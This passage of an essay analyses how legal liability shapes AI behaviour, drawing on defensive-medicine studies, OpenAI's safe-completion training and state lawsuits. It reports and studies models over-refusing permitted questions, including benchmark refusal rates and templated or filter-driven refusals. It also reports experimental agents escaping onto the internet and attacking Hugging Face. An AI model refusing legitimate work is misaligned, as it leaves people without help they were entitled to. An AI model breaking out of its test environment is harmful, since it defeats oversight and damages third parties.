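Doctors have faced these pressures for decades. Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly for fear of a lawsuit. In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of malpractice claims, including obstetrics and neurosurgery. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* reports that 93% of the 824 doctors who replied said they practiced defensively.

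Studdert's team distinguished "assurance behavior", such as ordering unnecessary tests and referrals, from "avoidance behavior", such as staying away from risky patients and procedures. Some 92% of the doctors reported assurance behavior. Of those who gave details of their most recent defensive act, 43% described a scan the patient did not need. Avoidance was less common, but 42% of the doctors had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or turning away patients with complicated conditions. A chatbot's sending everyone to a doctor resembles assurance behavior, and its refusing medical questions resembles avoidance.

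The survey relied on doctors who resent malpractice suits to report their own motives, at a time when malpractice insurance was unusually expensive and hard to get. It cannot show what they would have done if nobody could sue them.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) comes close to answering that question by studying care for military patients. Active-duty American service members could not sue over negligent care in a military hospital. Their families could sue over care in the same hospital, and service members could sue over care in a civilian one. When the military closed some of its hospitals, many service members had to go to civilian ones and so gained the right to sue.

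NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes an earlier version of the study, which used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Inpatient spending was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, and diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The researchers found no evidence that these patients fared worse. They caution that military doctors are more likely to be on salary than other doctors and people on active duty are healthier than most patients.

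Fear of lawsuits does not always lead to more treatment. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* uses the same military rule and finds suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits led to more cesareans. One possible reason is that patients can blame a doctor for the operation itself, while a blood test seldom hurts anyone. Studies of states that limited malpractice suits have also had mixed results, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*.

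Defensive medicine seems to add only modestly to total spending, even though nearly all the surveyed doctors admitted to practicing it. A review article, also called *Defensive Medicine*, puts most estimates at $50–65 billion a year, or less than 3% of American health spending. It also describes a study in which defensive spending seemed to protect doctors from malpractice claims. Doctors whose hospital patients cost about $39,000 each had a 0.3% chance of a claim in a year, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients cost about $20,000.

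Defensive habits can also become the standard by which courts judge everyone. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine* reports that 72% of neurosurgeons in a national survey said they ordered scans purely to protect themselves. It suggests that scans are becoming a routine part of a first visit for back pain, where doctors once relied on the patient's history and an examination. A doctor who still works that way is then easier to sue under a professional standard.

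This evidence supports the claim that liability changes behavior, but liability may not push developers in the same direction as doctors. Doctors usually protect themselves by doing more, because they owe every patient care and can be sued for a missed diagnosis. A developer seldom owes anything to someone whose question its model refuses, so it is safer for the model to do less. Gringras likens models trained to avoid harmful statements more than omissions to doctors who order too many tests, but doctors who turn patients away are the closer comparison. Financial incentives also differ, since a doctor may earn a fee from an unnecessary test, while a developer earns nothing from a refusal and may lose the customer.

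### OpenAI's move to safe completions

Developers have recently been moving away from refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI changed its training method for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse, which made them easy to mislead. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance when it was worded as an engineering problem, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

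Under the new method, OpenAI scores the reply instead of the request. During training, each reply receives a safety score (*s*) and a helpfulness score (*h*), both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, because its safety score, *s*, is 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6. A refusal can also score well if it explains itself and suggests a good alternative. In the incentive model's terms, OpenAI's reward penalizes omissions, which the law mostly does not.

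To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, then judged pairs of replies to 2,000 requests, mostly on topics related to illegal activity:

| | Replies judged safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
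|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The mistakes that remained also tended to be less serious. On questions about dangerous biology, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion model was slightly more likely to give an unsafe reply to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though the extra failures were probably minor.

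These results are encouraging for a developer worried about lawsuits because they suggest that a model can help more people without increasing harms of commission. But the tests covered crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data, not chest pain or suicidal users. They also measured the quality of replies without tracking what happened to people who relied on them. Other research has similar aims. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the refusal but steers the model's reply toward an explanation and a constructive alternative.

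### How often models still refuse too much

Refusal rates vary widely between models. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 questions about protein research, asking each question five times. Some questions concerned ordinary human proteins, and others concerned toxins or dangerous germs. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Grok 4.20 was the best at separating riskier questions from harmless ones but ranked only seventh for refusals overall, so a high refusal rate did not mean a model was good at choosing what to refuse. Half of the 18 leading models sometimes hedged but still helped when a question was risky, which a count of refusals would miss.

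Fixed rules seem to cause much of the remaining over-refusal. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models in *RefusalBench* had the same recorded reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this. It reports that the leading models now do so well on older over-refusal tests that these tests reveal little. On a harder test, made of requests that merely look harmful, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused about three-quarters of the unnecessary refusals.

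Refusal rates on questions like these range from almost zero to almost 95%, so there is no common practice for a court to adopt as the professional standard or for a cautious developer to copy.

### Did liability cause any of this?

Nothing published so far shows that concern about liability led OpenAI to move from refusals to safe completions. Yuan and colleagues justify the change by arguing that refusals are brittle and that safe completions are more helpful, and they do not mention lawsuits. That omission is weak evidence about motive, since a company is unlikely to discuss its legal exposure in a research paper that claimants could quote. OpenAI published the paper two weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued, so their suit cannot explain the change, although the suit against Character.AI was already under way.

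Competition is at least as plausible an explanation as liability. Weidener and colleagues note that developers openly compete to have the lowest rate of false refusals. American developers face the same tort law, yet in *RefusalBench* their models split into a group that refused often and a group that seldom did, so law alone cannot account for the difference. The fall in medical disclaimers between 2022 and 2025 is also hard to explain as a defensive response to liability.

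Some changes do look like responses to legal pressure. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026. By then the company faced many lawsuits over young users, but also new laws and bad publicity. To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparison like the one the military hospitals provided, for example between two uses of a model when a state gives developers immunity for only one of them.

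### Liability and the incentive not to know

A developer that relies on its model's judgment needs to test that judgment, and the results can be used against it in court. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. Test records can help show that a company was careful, but they may also help a claimant prove that the model caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. If a developer finds that its model misses 40% of heart attacks and releases it anyway, a patient's family could use that test as strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

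Makers of drugs and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products and report defects. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because no comparable regulation exists and society depends on developers themselves to discover what their models can do. The incentive not to monitor conversations, which came up in connection with Tumbler Ridge, is another example.

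Not testing is also risky, because a jury may find it careless in itself. The claimant would still have to show that a test would have prevented the injury, for instance by leading the developer to delay the release. But Ramakrishnan points out that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a developer cannot count on ignorance as a defense.

He thinks strict liability would not solve the problem. The developer would have even more to lose from evidence that its model caused an injury, because the claimant would need to prove little else. The developer might therefore prefer to publish the model for anyone to download, since victims would then struggle to show which model a wrongdoer had used. Under negligence, at least, a jury could hold that choice against the developer.

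Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures make developers that lose a case pay extra damages if they failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or did not hire independent evaluators. Directors who did not hire such evaluators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that even these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

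Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. A legislature could give developers immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, as the RISE Act would do in part, or it could set up a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. In the incentive model, immunity reduces both of the developer's shares to zero. Neither refusing nor answering carefully then has a legal advantage, so the quality of the answers would depend on customers and auditors. A fund would have much the same effect if every developer paid a flat fee, but it would work more like strict liability if the fees rose with the number of injuries.

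### When safety promises become evidence

Developers can also be sued over their public statements about safety. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states say OpenAI created a false impression of safety partly through its nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the age ratings of its app.

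OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system is perfect, according to Newsroom America. The suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

These suits do not fit the incentive model because they concern the company's public statements as well as the model's answers to users. In many states, an attorney general can win a deception case without proving that anyone was injured. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 1,000 misled users as a violation, OpenAI would owe $10 million.

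Other states have made similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. Texas has sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

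California sued OpenAI in November over a different kind of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents had gotten onto the internet and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts the attack with OpenAI's assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

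The same theory could apply to a behavior policy. If a developer published a rule that its model always gives the emergency number to users with chest pain, and knew from testing that the model often did not, a state could call the rule deceptive. A statement that the model aims to use good judgment would be much harder to prove false. Deception law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague policies, and a policy based on discretion is vaguer than a list of rules. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing its model's failure rates along with its goals.

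But candor does not always protect a company. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and that Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. After reading those complaints, a lawyer at another developer might well advise saying less about the next incident, which is the effect Ramakrishnan fears.

### Fixing a model after someone gets hurt

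Developers have more protection when they fix a model, because claimants generally cannot use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. In federal court, Rule of Evidence 407 also stops claimants from using these improvements to prove that a product was defective. Claimants can still use them for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the developer denies it.

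The protection is limited. Many federal courts apply it only to the change itself. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), for example, a federal appeals court held that the rule did not cover a manufacturer's analysis of a fire in one of its machines. A jury might therefore see an internal report on why a model missed a heart attack, even if it does not hear about the resulting fix. The rule also does not stop someone who was injured after the developer found a fix, but before it released one, from challenging the delay.

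California is less protective in product cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man was hurt when his vehicle went off a canyon road, and he blamed an aluminum gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because it read the state's rule against such evidence as covering negligence but not strict product liability. The court thought a mass producer would improve its product even if juries could hear about the change, to avoid further suits.

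This gives developers in the California cases another reason to argue that a chatbot is a service. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, claimants may be able to tell the jury about safeguards that OpenAI added after their relatives died. The reasoning in *Ault* fits chatbots fairly well, because a developer that left a known fault in place would face new claims from millions of other users. It fits less well when the change is a matter of judgment, such as how long a model should keep talking to someone in distress, because a company can postpone such a decision without seeming to ignore a defect.

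### Insurers' exclusions

Insurance affects how strongly a business feels the threat of a lawsuit. In Studdert's survey, doctors who lacked confidence in their malpractice insurance were more likely to practice defensively. Businesses that deploy chatbots now have a similar worry. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. It applies to almost any use of AI.

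A clinic whose insurance policies contained such exclusions would have to pay any claim over its symptom checker out of its own funds. It might ask the developer to promise to cover those losses, ask for a model that refuses more often, or stop offering the symptom checker. A large developer can afford to make a few such promises, but a small one may not be able to, so exclusions could favor the biggest companies.

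An exclusion also applies equally to carefully tested and untested models. An insurer that covered AI and charged less for models with low error rates would reward care before anyone was hurt. But it would need test results to set its prices, and the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from producing them.
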